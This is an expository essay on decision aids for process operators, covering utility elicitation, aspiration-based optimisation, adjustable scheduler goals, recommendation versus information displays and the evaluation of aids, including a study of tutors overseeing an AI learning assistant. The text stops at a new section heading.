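The obvious objection, from decision theory, is that an operator whose choices are consistent in certain ways has an objective function, whether or not anybody has written it down. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a numerical score, called a utility function. The person can compare any two options, never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and does not reverse a preference when the same third outcome is mixed into both options with the same probability. The fourth condition is technical and rules out infinitely good or bad outcomes.

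Wellman and Doyle argue in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* that goals alone are not enough for a planning program to choose an action. For example, the goal "keep the tank above 55 °C and the valve below half open" does not determine which of two successful plans is better, or what to do if no plan succeeds. They argue that utilities are a better basis for the choice, although utilities lack many of the computational advantages of goals.

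The theorem is correct, but it doesn't help a designer much. It shows that a consistent person has a utility function, but not that anyone can find it with reasonable effort or that it will be the same next month. Charny and Sheridan (1986), in *Satisficing Decision-Making in Supervisory Control*, expect it to change because operators of a complex process keep learning for a long time, and their preferences may drift as they learn. Charny and Sheridan also believe that people form their preferences partly by looking at the available options, so a function that an analyst measures beforehand may be out of date by the time the operator has seen those options.

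### Asking about lotteries

The classical way to find the function is multi-attribute utility theory. In its simplest form, the score of a result $x$ is

$U(x) = \sum_i k_i u_i(x_i)$

where $x_i$ is the result on goal $i$, $u_i$ converts it to a number between 0 (the worst level under consideration) and 1 (the best), and the weights $k_i$ add up to 1. This form is valid only if the value of doing well on one goal does not depend on the others. Otherwise the formula needs extra terms, and the analyst needs more answers.

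An extruder melts plastic and forces it through a shaped opening. Suppose its throughput ranges from 100 to 200 kg an hour, and the plastic stretches by 40 to 90 per cent before it tears. The analyst asks the operator to choose between 140 kg an hour for certain and a lottery that gives 200 with probability $p$ and 100 otherwise. The analyst then adjusts $p$ until the operator has no preference. If 200 kg has a utility of 1 and 100 kg has a utility of 0, and the operator has no preference at $p = 0.6$, then the utility of 140 kg is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$.

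Another lottery gives the weights. The operator chooses between a certain outcome, with the best throughput and the worst stretch, and a gamble that gives either the best of both or the worst of both. The operator is indifferent at some probability of getting the best of both, and that probability is the weight on throughput. With five goals and four intermediate levels of each, the analyst needs 20 indifference points before starting on the weights, and each takes several questions.

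Sheridan's own example of such a question is even harder. It compares a 0.7 chance of one result and a 0.3 chance of another with an even chance of a third or a fourth, and each result combines several goals. Fischhoff, in *Human Decision Making*, gives a medical version in which a patient has a 0.20 probability of not recovering from surgery and must say what increase in the chance of being alive in five years would exactly offset that risk. He complains that a formal theory or the programmer's convenience determines the form of such questions, when it should follow how the person thinks.

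An answer may also be misleading. Fischhoff notes that people can produce opinions even on fictitious topics, so a confident answer does not prove that the person had a preference. People also give inconsistent answers to differently worded versions of the same question. An analyst who asks about saleable plastic could get different weights from one who asks about waste, even if the two amounts always add up to the same total.

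Charny and Sheridan saw some of these difficulties in practice sessions, where two participants chose between pairs of options displayed as bar graphs. The participants ignored the graphs and compared the numbers one by one. They had usually lost interest after about twenty pairs, and they complained of tiredness and eye strain. Two people are a small sample, and Sheridan gives no figures to support his verdict that these techniques are disasters in practice. Wierzbicki, who developed a rival method, accepts in *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (1980) that utility methods had many successful applications, particularly where the alternatives had been listed and there were not too many of them. The case against lotteries is much stronger for an operator who has to make a new trade-off every hour.

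### Naming an aspiration instead

In Wierzbicki's approach, the user states desired results instead of weights or probabilities. He compares the user to a boss with a very obliging staff. The boss sets a target for every goal, and the staff work out a plan without trying to guess the boss's deeper preferences. The boss then accepts the plan or changes the targets. Wierzbicki admits that real staff bargain and real bosses are inconsistent, but a computer program can take the staff's role.

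The program first optimises the goals one at a time and shows the user the best and worst levels each goal reaches. The user then names an *aspiration*, a desired level for every goal. The program returns an achievable result and a few alternatives, which it finds by shifting the aspiration towards each goal in turn. The shifts are large when the aspiration is far from anything achievable, which gives a broad survey, and small when it is close, which shows the neighbourhood in detail. The user accepts one of the results or names a new aspiration. Grauer, Lewandowski and Wierzbicki (1982), in *Methodology and Use of Multiple-Objective Decision Making in Chemical Engineering*, report that this usually takes 10 to 20 rounds.

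Every result the program returns is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no achievable result is better on one goal without being worse on another. In satisficing as the economist Herbert Simon described it, the decision maker stops on reaching the aspiration. Wierzbicki's program goes on to improve every goal further if it can, so he calls its behaviour "quasi-satisficing".

The program needs a rule for what counts as nearest to the aspiration, or furthest above it. A standard version, which Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, sets out with several variants, is to choose the achievable result $q$ that maximises

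$s(q) = \min_i w_i(q_i - a_i) + \varepsilon \sum_i w_i(q_i - a_i)$

where $q_i$ is the result on goal $i$, $a_i$ is the aspiration for that goal, and $w_i$ converts its units to a common scale. (For a goal that should be low, such as cost, the difference changes sign.) The first term is the smallest weighted gain over the aspiration, and it is negative if the result falls short anywhere. Maximising it means helping whichever goal is furthest behind. The second term, with $\varepsilon$ set to a small number such as 0.01, mainly breaks ties.

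### Four settings of an extruder

Grauer and colleagues describe a study of a real extruder with three goals: throughput, electricity use and quality. The example here has two goals, and its numbers are invented. Throughput varies by 100 kg an hour and stretch by 50 percentage points, so the weights are 1/100 and 1/50. The last two columns show the smallest weighted gain for two aspirations.

| Setting | Throughput (kg/h) | Stretch (%) | Aspiration 150 kg/h, 55% | Aspiration 180 kg/h, 45% |
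|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| B | 140 | 60 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| C | 200 | 40 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| D | 140 | 55 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The operator first asks for 150 kg an hour and 55 per cent stretch, which no setting achieves. Settings B and D both fall 10 kg short and tie at −0.1 on the first term. If the program used only that term, it could return D, even though B has the same throughput and makes better plastic. The second term breaks the tie, because B's weighted gains of −0.1 and +0.1 cancel out, while D's are −0.1 and 0. B therefore scores −0.100 and D scores −0.101, so the program returns B.

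The operator now knows that a throughput of 150 kg an hour and a stretch of 55 per cent are not available together. Suppose a customer with a large order will accept a stretch of 45 per cent. The operator changes the aspiration to 180 and 45, and the program returns C, which exceeds the throughput target by 20 kg an hour and falls 5 points short of the stretch target. For a customer who wants more stretch, the operator might try 110 and 85, and would get A.

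With a modest aspiration of 120 and 50, the program differs from ordinary satisficing. B and D both meet the aspiration, so Simon's decision maker would take whichever came up first. The program returns B, with a smallest gain of +0.2, and the operator can tell from the positive number that the target was lower than it needed to be.

A weighted sum would not select B, whatever fixed weights it used. B beats A only if an extra kilogram an hour is worth at least 0.75 points of stretch, but it beats C only if that kilogram is worth no more than a third of a point. An engineer who tried different weights would see the advice jump from A to C and might never learn that the compromise existed.

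Wierzbicki's method still has an objective function, $s$, which he describes as a kind of proxy utility function. But the operator can change it between rounds by typing in a new aspiration in kilograms and percentages. The designer still chooses the weights, but Wierzbicki proved that a user can reach practically any Pareto-optimal result by moving the aspiration alone. Badly chosen weights may therefore lengthen the search, but they do not put good results out of reach. He also argues that someone who revises the aspiration sensibly can end up at the maximum of their own utility function, so an operator who is as consistent as von Neumann and Morgenstern require can use the method too.

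The method does need a process model, which the program uses to work out which results are achievable. If the model's predictions for setting C are wrong, the operator will adjust the aspiration towards a result that the extruder cannot produce.

### What people did with aspirations and weights

Grauer and colleagues say that, in their experience, decision makers find it easier to think in terms of aspirations than trade-offs or utilities, but they report no experiment on this. Charny and Sheridan got less encouraging results with GraMAD, a program they built that let users set both weights and limits for each goal. Two participants each worked through six problems with five goals and around a hundred Pareto-optimal options.

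In informal trials, when the experimenters removed the weights and left only the aspiration, participants struggled to choose the next aspiration because they could not say they wanted more of one thing relative to another. With both tools, one participant used limits to narrow the options and weights to choose among them, while the other used limits to hold down undesirable quantities and weights to increase desirable ones.

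Both participants often invented their own criteria. In a problem about visiting promotions for time-share flats, one cared only about the total value of the coupons divided by the total time spent. That is an objective function, so it gives the objection from decision theory some support. But it is a ratio, and the program offered only weights and limits on the five original quantities. The designers could not have known in advance that this participant would want that ratio.

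It is hard to know how much the participants cared about the problems. Three of them were designed to have real consequences, such as winning nickels, but these turned out to be the least interesting.

Some newer methods return to pairwise comparison but try to get more out of each answer. In *preference-based optimisation*, a program shows a person two results, such as two recordings of a controller at work, and asks which is better. It then fits a score $g$ to the answers, often by assuming that

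$P(x \text{ preferred to } x') = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(g(x) - g(x'))}}$

and uses $g$ to decide which result to try next. The person never sees a lottery, and the formula tolerates some inconsistency, since it treats each answer as only probably right. However, the comparisons may become as tiresome as they did for Charny and Sheridan's participants. The score also summarises past answers, so it will lag behind an operator whose priorities have just changed.

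If there are only a few plans to compare, an aid can list them and leave the trade-off to the operators, as GridOptions does.

### Picking points on a path

An operator can also guide a search without stating any goals. In Charny's grid trials, people chose points for the program to connect. Because each step had to lead to a neighbouring cell, fixing a few points left the program little to search.

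The program can check the person's choices by ignoring every other chosen point and recalculating the route. If the new route collects more reward, the ignored points were reducing the reward. Sheridan reports that this had not yet happened and that the calculations confirmed people's hunches. However, he calls the trials informal and gives neither the number of participants nor their scores.

In a plant, unlike in these trials, an operator may choose a point for a reason that is not in the program, such as avoiding a speed at which a fan vibrates. If a route without that point were better, the difference would show how much the operator gave up to avoid the vibration, rather than that the operator had made a mistake.

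### Changing the goals during a mission

The most careful test of adjustable goals comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues had 30 people each supervise four simulated vehicles, one of them armed. The vehicles had to search an area for ten hidden targets, track them, and destroy the hostile ones when the rules allowed. A scheduler proposed which vehicle should do each task, and the participant accepted, modified or rejected the plan.

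One group of participants worked with a fixed objective function. The second could select one of five goals at a time: covering area, carrying out the participant's own search requests, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets, or saving fuel. The third could select any combination of the five. A selected goal had a weight of 1 and an unselected goal had a weight of 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 when unselected. The experimenters let participants only switch goals on or off because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

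Each participant did two 20-minute missions. In one the orders stayed the same, and in the other they changed every five minutes, for example from searching widely to tracking every known target closely.

Overall performance did not differ significantly between the groups in area searched, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed. People who could choose only one goal changed it 28.3 times per mission on average, compared with 12.4 times for people who could combine goals. The one-goal group found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when their orders were to prioritise searching. But all three people who destroyed a target when their orders forbade it were also in that group. This would happen by chance about one time in eleven if the interface made no difference, so it suggests a possible risk but does not establish one.

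People who could combine goals answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other two groups. They also rated their own performance and confidence highest, although they did no better on the overall measures. An interface that makes people feel more successful than they are could be a problem, particularly if they then check the plans less.

The lack of an overall difference is hard to interpret. With ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The fixed objective was also a different formula from the adjustable ones, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of being able to adjust the objective. Clare and colleagues say it remains open whether participants helped the system achieve more than it could have alone.

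The scores also reflected only the goals that the experimenters had chosen. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned missions in advance. The participants made the best plans, judged by the target value and mission time that the instructions emphasised, with the interface that did not let them change the objective. But they gave their highest ratings to the interface with the most control. They said afterwards that they had also considered other things, such as how much risk they would tolerate. Their plans may have been better by their own standards, so it is difficult to measure operators' performance when nobody has settled the goals.

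### Choosing the plan first and the goals afterwards

In the MIT experiment, one participant who could combine goals wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things". This person was using the goal settings to get a particular plan rather than to describe what the mission needed. With any aid that has adjustable goals, an operator who already favours a plan may adjust the goals until the aid recommends it, then cite the recommendation as support.

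The objection is especially serious for Wierzbicki's method because its flexibility lets operators get the setting they already want. An operator who wants setting C can enter aspirations of 200 kg an hour and 40 per cent, and the program will return C. The recommendation then shows only that C is Pareto-optimal. That is useful, since no aspiration will produce D, but it gives no reason to choose C over A or B.

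The method exists to let people change their goals after seeing the options, and doing so is not wrong in itself. The operator who lowered the stretch target for the large order had learned that the original target was impossible and had a customer who would accept less. An operator who likes running the machine fast could have made the same change. Both would end with the same settings, so an aid that stores only the final settings cannot help anyone tell the two cases apart.

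GraMAD had several features that could help, although Charny and Sheridan built them for other purposes and did not test them for this one. Each time a participant asked for advice, the program recorded the weights, limits, recommendation and time. In some problems, participants also had to pick the option they thought best before using the aid. With both records, a reviewer could see whether the goals moved step by step towards a plan that the operator had named at the start.

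GraMAD also displayed how far each weight could move, with the others fixed, before the recommendation changed. An aid could do the same for aspirations. In the extruder example, with the stretch target at 55 per cent, the program recommends B until the throughput target reaches about 170 kg an hour, then switches to C. If an operator sees this and raises the target from 150 to 171, that looks more like steering than a new estimate of demand, and a supervisor could reasonably ask why they chose 171. But the display makes steering easier to do as well as easier to notice, so it would be unwise to provide it without the log.

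Fischhoff suggests that programs could help people clarify their values by showing what the same trade-offs would imply in other problems. This could also test an operator's reasons. If the operator accepts weaker plastic today because the order is large, the aid can apply today's aspiration to last month's orders and list the decisions that would have changed. An operator whose priorities have really changed should be willing to accept most of those changes or explain what was different about those orders.

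## Whether an aid should recommend an action or supply information

An aid on a cement kiln can display "raise coal by 0.05 tonnes an hour" and wait for the operator to accept or reject the change. Another can show that the back end is cold and the oxygen is low, and predict what more coal would do with and without a faster fan. Both aids could run on the same process model, but the first gives the operator a finished answer to judge, while the second helps the operator work out the answer.

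Woods argued in *Cognitive Technologies* in 1985 that having a program recommend actions often makes poor use of both the program and the person using it. He described a hypothetical expert system, a program that reasons from rules collected from specialists. The program decides which data it needs, and the user fetches them. The program then offers a solution, perhaps with a justification, and the user acts on it or overrides it.

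### Gathering data and catching mistakes

Designers of aids that recommend an action concentrate on getting correct solutions. They usually leave the user to collect the data and carry out the decision, so the user becomes an interface between the program and its surroundings. If users ignore the program, the designers tend to treat this as a problem of acceptance and look for a remedy outside the program. Woods, for example, quotes two designers of a medical system who wanted doctors to be able to enter the facts they considered important, even if the program did not use them.

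The user also has to catch the program's mistakes, usually without any help. Woods borrows an example from Finegold, in which an experienced circuit designer works with a program that lays out the wiring. The program works alone until only five wires are left that it cannot connect, and the designer has to finish. He does not know why the program put anything where it did, so he has to rethink the layout from the beginning.

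Some arithmetic shows how an operator can make a good aid worse. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the aid is right, $f$ the share of right advice that the operator rejects, and $h$ the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. If the operator finds the right answer in a share $q$ of the rejected cases, the two together are right in a share

$P = a(1 - f) + q[af + (1 - a)h]$

of all cases. Suppose the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and the operator rejects 10 per cent of its good advice and 60 per cent of its bad advice. In 100 cases, that is nine good recommendations and six bad ones. The operator must solve more than nine of those 15 cases correctly to do better than the aid alone. If the aid is right 99 per cent of the time and $f$ and $h$ stay the same, the operator needs to be right in about 94 per cent of the rejected cases.

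Real operators would probably reject a better aid's advice less often, whether from justified trust or from automation bias. But the operator and program together could clearly do worse than the program alone, as Woods worried, even if the operator catches most of the program's mistakes.

An operator can guard against a wrong recommendation by solving the problem independently and comparing answers. The operator and the aid then do the same job, and Woods leaves open whether that is more reliable than having each contribute something different. It also takes as long as working without the aid.

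Confidence figures help less than they seem to. Woods points out that the figures often only rank the possibilities by likelihood, although they look like exact measurements. If a program assigns 0.8 to a faulty sensor and 0.4 to an overheating bearing, the sensor fault need not be twice as likely. Even if it is, the operator may be right to deal with the bearing first, because a burnt-out bearing costs more.

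### Wrong whichever way the operator chooses

The operator in Woods's example is responsible for the outcome and has formal authority to override the program. But if a mistaken override would have serious consequences, the operator may never override it. Another operator may look for reasons to distrust the program and reject everything it recommends. Woods calls this a double bind between responsibility and authority.

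*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a study by Hirschhorn of a nuclear power plant. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, the American regulator encouraged plants to write detailed work procedures, and this plant's managers told staff to follow them word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and situations arose that nobody had anticipated. Workers might do the job badly if they followed a bad procedure, would break the rule if they departed from it, and would slow the work substantially if they always waited for formal permission to deviate. Licensed staff could also be fined personally for errors. Workers coped by working covertly, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

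A computer's recommendation can have the same effect even if its designers call it advice. An investigator can later blame the operator for rejecting a correct recommendation or following a wrong one. The investigator can also blame an operator who rightly distrusted the recommendation but whose own plan failed.

Part of this problem comes from the employer, not the aid. Managers could reduce it without changing the software by judging staff on what they could have known at the time. An aid that only supplies information does not protect operators from hindsight either, because they can easily be blamed for missing the one display that mattered. The case against recommendations is strongest where the operator has neither the time nor the data to form a separate opinion, because the authority to override is then of little use.

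### Technicians and a question-and-answer system

In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who used a troubleshooting expert system of the kind Woods had criticised. The system controlled the diagnosis by asking questions, which the technicians answered. Any problem solving the technicians did themselves was separate from their exchange with the program. Woods and colleagues report that this arrangement was very brittle when a case had complicating factors. They say that such a system has to cope in practice with new situations, special conditions, mistakes in following its instructions, and bugs in the program.

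If a technician measures the voltage at the wrong terminal and enters zero, the program will treat the power supply as dead and base its next questions on that. The technician may answer all of them correctly and still get a wrong diagnosis. A technician who has been thinking about the fault might notice a lit lamp, which rules out a dead supply, but one who only answers questions has little reason to look at the lamp. So the technicians best placed to recover from a mistake are those who think about the fault themselves, which the designers didn't ask them to do.

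Active users do not always succeed, though. According to Woods and colleagues, some nuclear operators who worked from paper instructions in real and simulated accidents kept following them after circumstances had changed. Others saw that the instructions no longer fitted but adapted them badly, for example by missing a side effect. An aid that supplies information has to help users adapt their plans, or it will only replace the first kind of failure with the second.

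### Commenting on the operator's plan

Woods recommends, among other alternatives, a program that criticises the operator's own plan. If a kiln operator proposes to add coal, the program might warn that the extra coal may not burn completely, because the oxygen is down to 1.21 per cent and the fan speed has not changed. The operator can then speed up the fan too, as Peray and Waddell's textbook advises in case 10. The program needs a rule that coal requires air, but it does not need an objective function, because it never has to choose the best plan. This kind of program therefore suits processes whose goals nobody has settled.

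Woods supports this approach with studies by Alty and Coombs of people who advised computer users at universities. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for particular facts, thought about them, and gave an answer with little explanation. The answer usually solved a problem, but often not the user's real one. In the more successful sessions, an experienced user and a specialist shared control and worked out together what the problem was. However, the users' experience may explain the success as much as the shared control does, so the result is weak evidence about how to advise a beginner.

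### Giving operators the designer's reasons

Designers cannot foresee every disturbance, so they need somebody on site who can take over. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, conclude that operators in effect complete the design when an unforeseen event occurs. To do this, they need to know why the designers built the plant as they did.

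Manuals usually explain how each part behaves, but operators are seldom told why it was chosen. Rasmussen and Goodstein say that many of these reasons are implicit in company practice or in a designer's personal preferences. When an operating company asks its supplier about them, the person who knew has often moved to another job, and someone has to search the minutes of old project meetings. Operators of a small plant learn most of the reasons from experience, but a large and dangerous plant has some features that exist only for events its operators may never have seen.

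The missing reasons matter most when someone is deciding whether to override an interlock, a device that blocks an action under certain conditions. Suppose the heated tank has an interlock that shuts off the steam when the water stops flowing. With the valve half open, still water at 60 °C would take about 18 minutes to boil. If boiling is the only danger, an operator could safely override the interlock for five minutes. But the designer may have added it because water next to the coil boils much sooner than the thermometer suggests. The interlock behaves the same way in both cases, so the operator cannot learn the designer's reason by watching it.

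An experiment by Smith and Goodman, which Woods and colleagues describe, supports part of this argument. People who assembled an electrical circuit from a plain list of steps made more mistakes than people whose instructions also explained how the steps related to the circuit's structure and function. Both groups were carrying out a known task, though, and the argument for supplying design reasons is mainly about tasks that nobody has planned.

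### One fault at five levels

Rasmussen and Goodstein arrange the information about a plant in five levels, from its purpose down to its physical equipment. The scaled coil from the tank example shows how the levels work. The valve is half open and the inflow is at 15 °C, but the water has settled at 55 °C instead of 60 °C. Warming one litre of water by 1 °C takes one kilocalorie, so warming 50 litres a minute by 40 °C takes 2,000 kilocalories a minute. A clean coil would supply 2,250.

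| Level | What it covers | The tank with a scaled coil |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Production targets and safety limits | The factory wants 60 °C and gets 55 °C |
| Abstract function | Balances of energy and material | The water takes up 2,000 kcal a minute instead of 2,250 |
| General function | Heating, cooling, circulation | Water flows normally, but heating is weak |
| Physical function | How each piece of equipment performs | The coil can add 4.0 °C a minute instead of 4.5 °C |
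| Physical form | Layout and condition of the parts | Mineral scale covers the coil |

Reading down the table shows how the plant does something, and reading up shows why. The coil is there to heat the water, and the heating is there to supply the energy that keeps the water at 60 °C. The effects of a fault also move up the table, from the scale to water that is five degrees too cold.

In an emergency, Rasmussen and Goodstein would have the operator start at the top, by asking whether the factory can tolerate 55 °C or should stop production. If the factory needs 60 °C, the operator next asks whether the plant can supply the missing heat some other way. Opening the valve to about 56 per cent would supply it. Finding and removing the scale generally comes last, unless the operator needs to know the cause to understand what is happening.

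### Displays that show the plant's limits

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen used these levels as the basis of *ecological interface design*, which they introduced in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It aims to display the physical laws and limits of a process so that operators can see directly when something violates them. Researchers first applied and evaluated it in nuclear power plant systems.

For the tank, such a display could place two bars side by side, one for the heat the coil should deliver at the current valve setting and one for the heat the water takes up. With scale on the coil, the bars read 2,250 and 2,000. A clean coil with the inflow at 10 °C also gives a steady 55 °C, but then both bars read 2,250.

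Because the display does not depend on a list of faults, low steam pressure would open the same gap between the bars even if the designer had never thought of it. A second pair of bars could show how fast water enters and leaves the tank. If the outlet were partly blocked, they might read 50 and 30 litres a minute, and the operator would know that the tank was gaining 20 litres a minute while the thermometer still showed 60 °C.

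The display depends on its sensors. If the inflow is at 10 °C but its thermometer is stuck at 15 °C, the display shows a heat uptake of 2,000 and the operator looks for scale that is not there. The operator may be less likely to question the two bars than a recommendation to clean the coil, because the bars look like facts rather than an opinion. Rasmussen and Goodstein want the computer to check readings against one another and against physical laws. This would help here only if another measurement could reveal that the thermometer was stuck.

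A nuclear example shows the risk of relying on one telltale sign for diagnosis. In a pressurised water reactor, radioactive water from the core passes through tubes in a steam generator and heats clean water outside them. If a tube breaks, operators can normally identify the fault quickly from radiation on the clean side. Woods and colleagues consider a variant in which a power failure has cut off the flow to the radiation sensors. The remaining early signs, low level and low pressure, fit several faults. The best clue is an unusually high water level in one steam generator, which takes time to develop. As expected, diagnosis was much slower without the radiation signal, both in real accidents and in simulator runs with experienced crews.

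Advice that depended on the radiation signal would fail in this variant. A display of the water balance might help, because one circuit loses water and the other gains it. But the display could not show the high level before that level developed. Rasmussen and Goodstein also suggest storing procedures by function instead of by event. An operator could then look up how to restore the cooling water before knowing which pipe or tube had broken.

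### When a recommendation is better

All of this takes time, and Rasmussen and Goodstein accept that some faults leave too little of it. For those faults, they expect designers to automate the response or require operators to follow a fixed procedure. Under their proposal, the computer combines the measurements, but operators have the extra job of finding the right display or asking the right question.

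Suppose the tank with the blocked outlet has room for only another 100 litres, so it will overflow in five minutes. An experienced operator can see what to do from the readings of 50 and 30, but a trainee might spend those five minutes working out what the bars mean. A recommendation to close the inlet would be much more useful to the trainee, and to an experienced operator dealing with three other alarms.

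Woods calls the assumption that users are incompetent "almost always unwarranted", and says that people and programs usually have partial, overlapping expertise. That may be true of the specialists he had in mind, but a plant also has to run at night with its newest staff, who may know less. *Beyond Intelligent Interfaces* (1992), a paper on systems that share problem solving with their users, allows the division of roles to depend on the user's knowledge, the user's goals and the type of task.

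Woods says that designers should first find out what limits performance. If people are inconsistent or forget things, he accepts that a second problem solver may be a suitable remedy. But if operators stick with their first explanation of a fault, a recommendation could narrow their thinking further. A recommendation could therefore help a tired operator who has forgotten a step but harm one who is committed to the wrong explanation.

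An aid can also recommend an action and show the evidence for it, as the kiln system could by listing the four cases behind its change to the coal feed. Woods prefers to treat a program's output as evidence in any case, and a designer can weaken that evidence by tuning the program too cautiously. If an alarm detects all ten faults in 1,000 checks but also sounds in 50 of the 990 healthy cases, only one alarm in six is real, and operators will learn to doubt it although it never misses a fault. Rasmussen and Goodstein add that a system may lose credibility when it mixes facts, rules of thumb and other people's advice. A designer who combines them should at least label each kind clearly.

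### Eight tutors and an AI learning assistant

A field study suggests that good information is not enough if the person cannot see what their decisions achieve. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI assistant that 159 students used for statistics exercises. Each tutor read anonymised conversations after they ended and wrote feedback on at least five a week.

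The tutors formed their own view of each conversation, as Woods wanted, and did not just accept or reject a verdict from the program. But they found the work repetitive, felt little connection with the students, and could not see whether their feedback made any difference. For most of the term it made none, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it change the assistant. The assistant was updated with the tutors' collective feedback only once.

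Faas and colleagues then made six changes to the interface. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on, which made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing with other tutors gave them a sense of community. The tutors still weren't sure whether their interventions mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot compensate when what overseers do has no effect on how the system behaves. This fits Woods's complaint about responsibility without usable authority, although here the lecturer's decision caused the problem, not a recommendation.

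The study is small, and reading old conversations is very different from running a kiln. It also did not compare recommendations with information, so it cannot show which is better, but it is evidence against the idea that removing the recommendation is enough to make someone an effective overseer.

Faas and colleagues argue that a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight. They draw on Baum and Laux's distinction between overseers who form their judgements independently and those whose judgements depend partly on how the system represents the situation. This dependence is easy to see when an overseer approves recommendations, but an information aid can create it too. A filter that hid every conversation in which the assistant had high confidence would also hide its high-confidence mistakes. The operator of a kiln or a tank needs at least one source of evidence that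 does not pass through the aid, even if it is only the sound of a pump.

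## Testing an aid when the right answer is unknown

The arithmetic for accepted and rejected advice depends on knowing how often the aid was right, which nobody can count directly on a cement kiln. If the aid recommends 0.05 tonnes more coal an hour and the operator adds none, the clinker that comes out hours later shows the result without the extra coal, and nobody finds out what the extra coal would have done.

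Scoring advice requires a standard. Suppose an evaluator had a complete one, a function $S(x, u)$ that correctly scored every action $u$ in every state $x$ of the process. A computer could then try out the available actions on this function and take

$u^* = \arg\max_u S(x, u)$

which is the action with the highest score. The plant would need neither the aid nor, for this decision, the operator. So if somebody can test an aid completely, an automatic controller could often replace it.

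Evaluators sometimes have a known result to test an aid against. A laboratory may report tomorrow that today's lime was poor, which is too late to guide the operator's action but still lets evaluators score the advice. They can use a fuel bill to score a month of operation, but not any single change to the coal feed. Experimenters who break a valve in a simulator know exactly what is wrong, which nobody knows at a real plant.

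Most evaluations therefore combine several partial standards. Adelman, Donnell and colleagues (1984), in *Issues in the Design and Evaluation of Decision-Analytic Aids*, a report for the US Army, accept that the correct decision is unlikely to be known. They suggest measuring speed and errors, asking the users, and having outside experts observe. They would start with cheap tests of whether people can use the aid and whether its model makes sense, and leave the expensive field test until last. This order limits the money lost on a bad aid, but an aid can pass all the cheap tests and still make no difference to how the plant runs.

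### Planting faults in a simulator

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested an aid on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The aid uses an influence diagram, a network of variables that gives each possible fault a probability and each result a utility. It recommends the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

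$EU(a) = \sum_j U(a, h_j)\,P(h_j \mid \epsilon)$

where $h_j$ is a possible state of the plant, such as a failed valve, and $\epsilon$ is the evidence from the instruments. The diagram looks ten minutes ahead but gives only ranges, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A reinforcement learning agent then picks an exact figure, such as 5.6. If the agent's figure lies outside the range, the operator sees only the range.

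The 48 volunteers were mostly students, and the majority were taking master's degrees in chemical engineering. Twenty-five of them had the aid and 23 did not, but everyone could look up a written procedure for each alarm on the screen. Each person faced three faults:

1. The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, so the operator had to adjust the nitrogen by hand.
2. The tank's main nitrogen supply failed. The backup started slowly, so the operator also had to turn down a pump to slow the fall in pressure.
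3. A temperature control failed and nobody could repair it from the control room. The operator had to call the supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague went to the equipment.

The table shows the average times in seconds for 21 people in each group. Reaction time runs until the operator takes manual control, and response time until the operator sets the correct value.

| Fault | Reaction, no aid | Reaction, aid | Response, no aid | Response, aid |
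|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature control | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The people with the aid reacted much faster to the first two faults, and those differences were statistically significant. Neither time differed significantly for the third fault, which was the most complicated.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues also graded people by how quickly they cleared the low-pressure alarm. They rated the fastest quarter optimal, the next quarter good and everyone else poor. These grades can show that one group was faster than the other, but about half the participants will be rated poor however well they all do.

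Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, analysed the same experiment by averaging across all three faults. The groups with and without the aid recovered the plant at nearly the same rate, and the consequences, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were similarly serious in both. The aid made people faster, but there is little sign that it made the plant safer. The paper is inconsistent about overall performance, which was better without the aid according to its results but better with it according to its discussion.

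The experimenters knew which fault they had planted, but they still needed a standard for the right response. One of their measures, which they call accuracy, is the distance between what a person did and a fixed value in the operating manual. The group with the aid did better on this measure, which shows that they kept closer to the manual. That is useful if the manual is right for the current state of the plant.

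Another measure counts any departure from the agent's own suggestion as an error. Abbas and colleagues support this by noting that people who departed further from the suggestions had worse outcomes. But a confused participant would probably both ignore the suggestions and mishandle the plant, so the same pattern could appear even if the suggestions were mediocre.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the aid reduced workload, but the overall workload score did not differ significantly between the groups. Of its six components, only frustration differed significantly. If the components were independent, chance alone would produce at least one difference that strong in about one experiment in nine.

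The designers built the aid from the physical equations of the process, and the simulator presumably uses much the same equations. If so, the test could not reveal errors in them. The test of the Iranian kiln controller had the same weakness, because its designers ran it on their own model. The aid would face a harder test if someone else chose the faults and included some that the aid's designers had not listed.

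In a simulator, unlike in a real plant, an evaluator can save the plant's state, try the operator's action, restore the saved state and try the aid's action. The evaluator can then compare the results of both actions from the same moment, provided the simulator predicts them correctly.

### Agreement with operators

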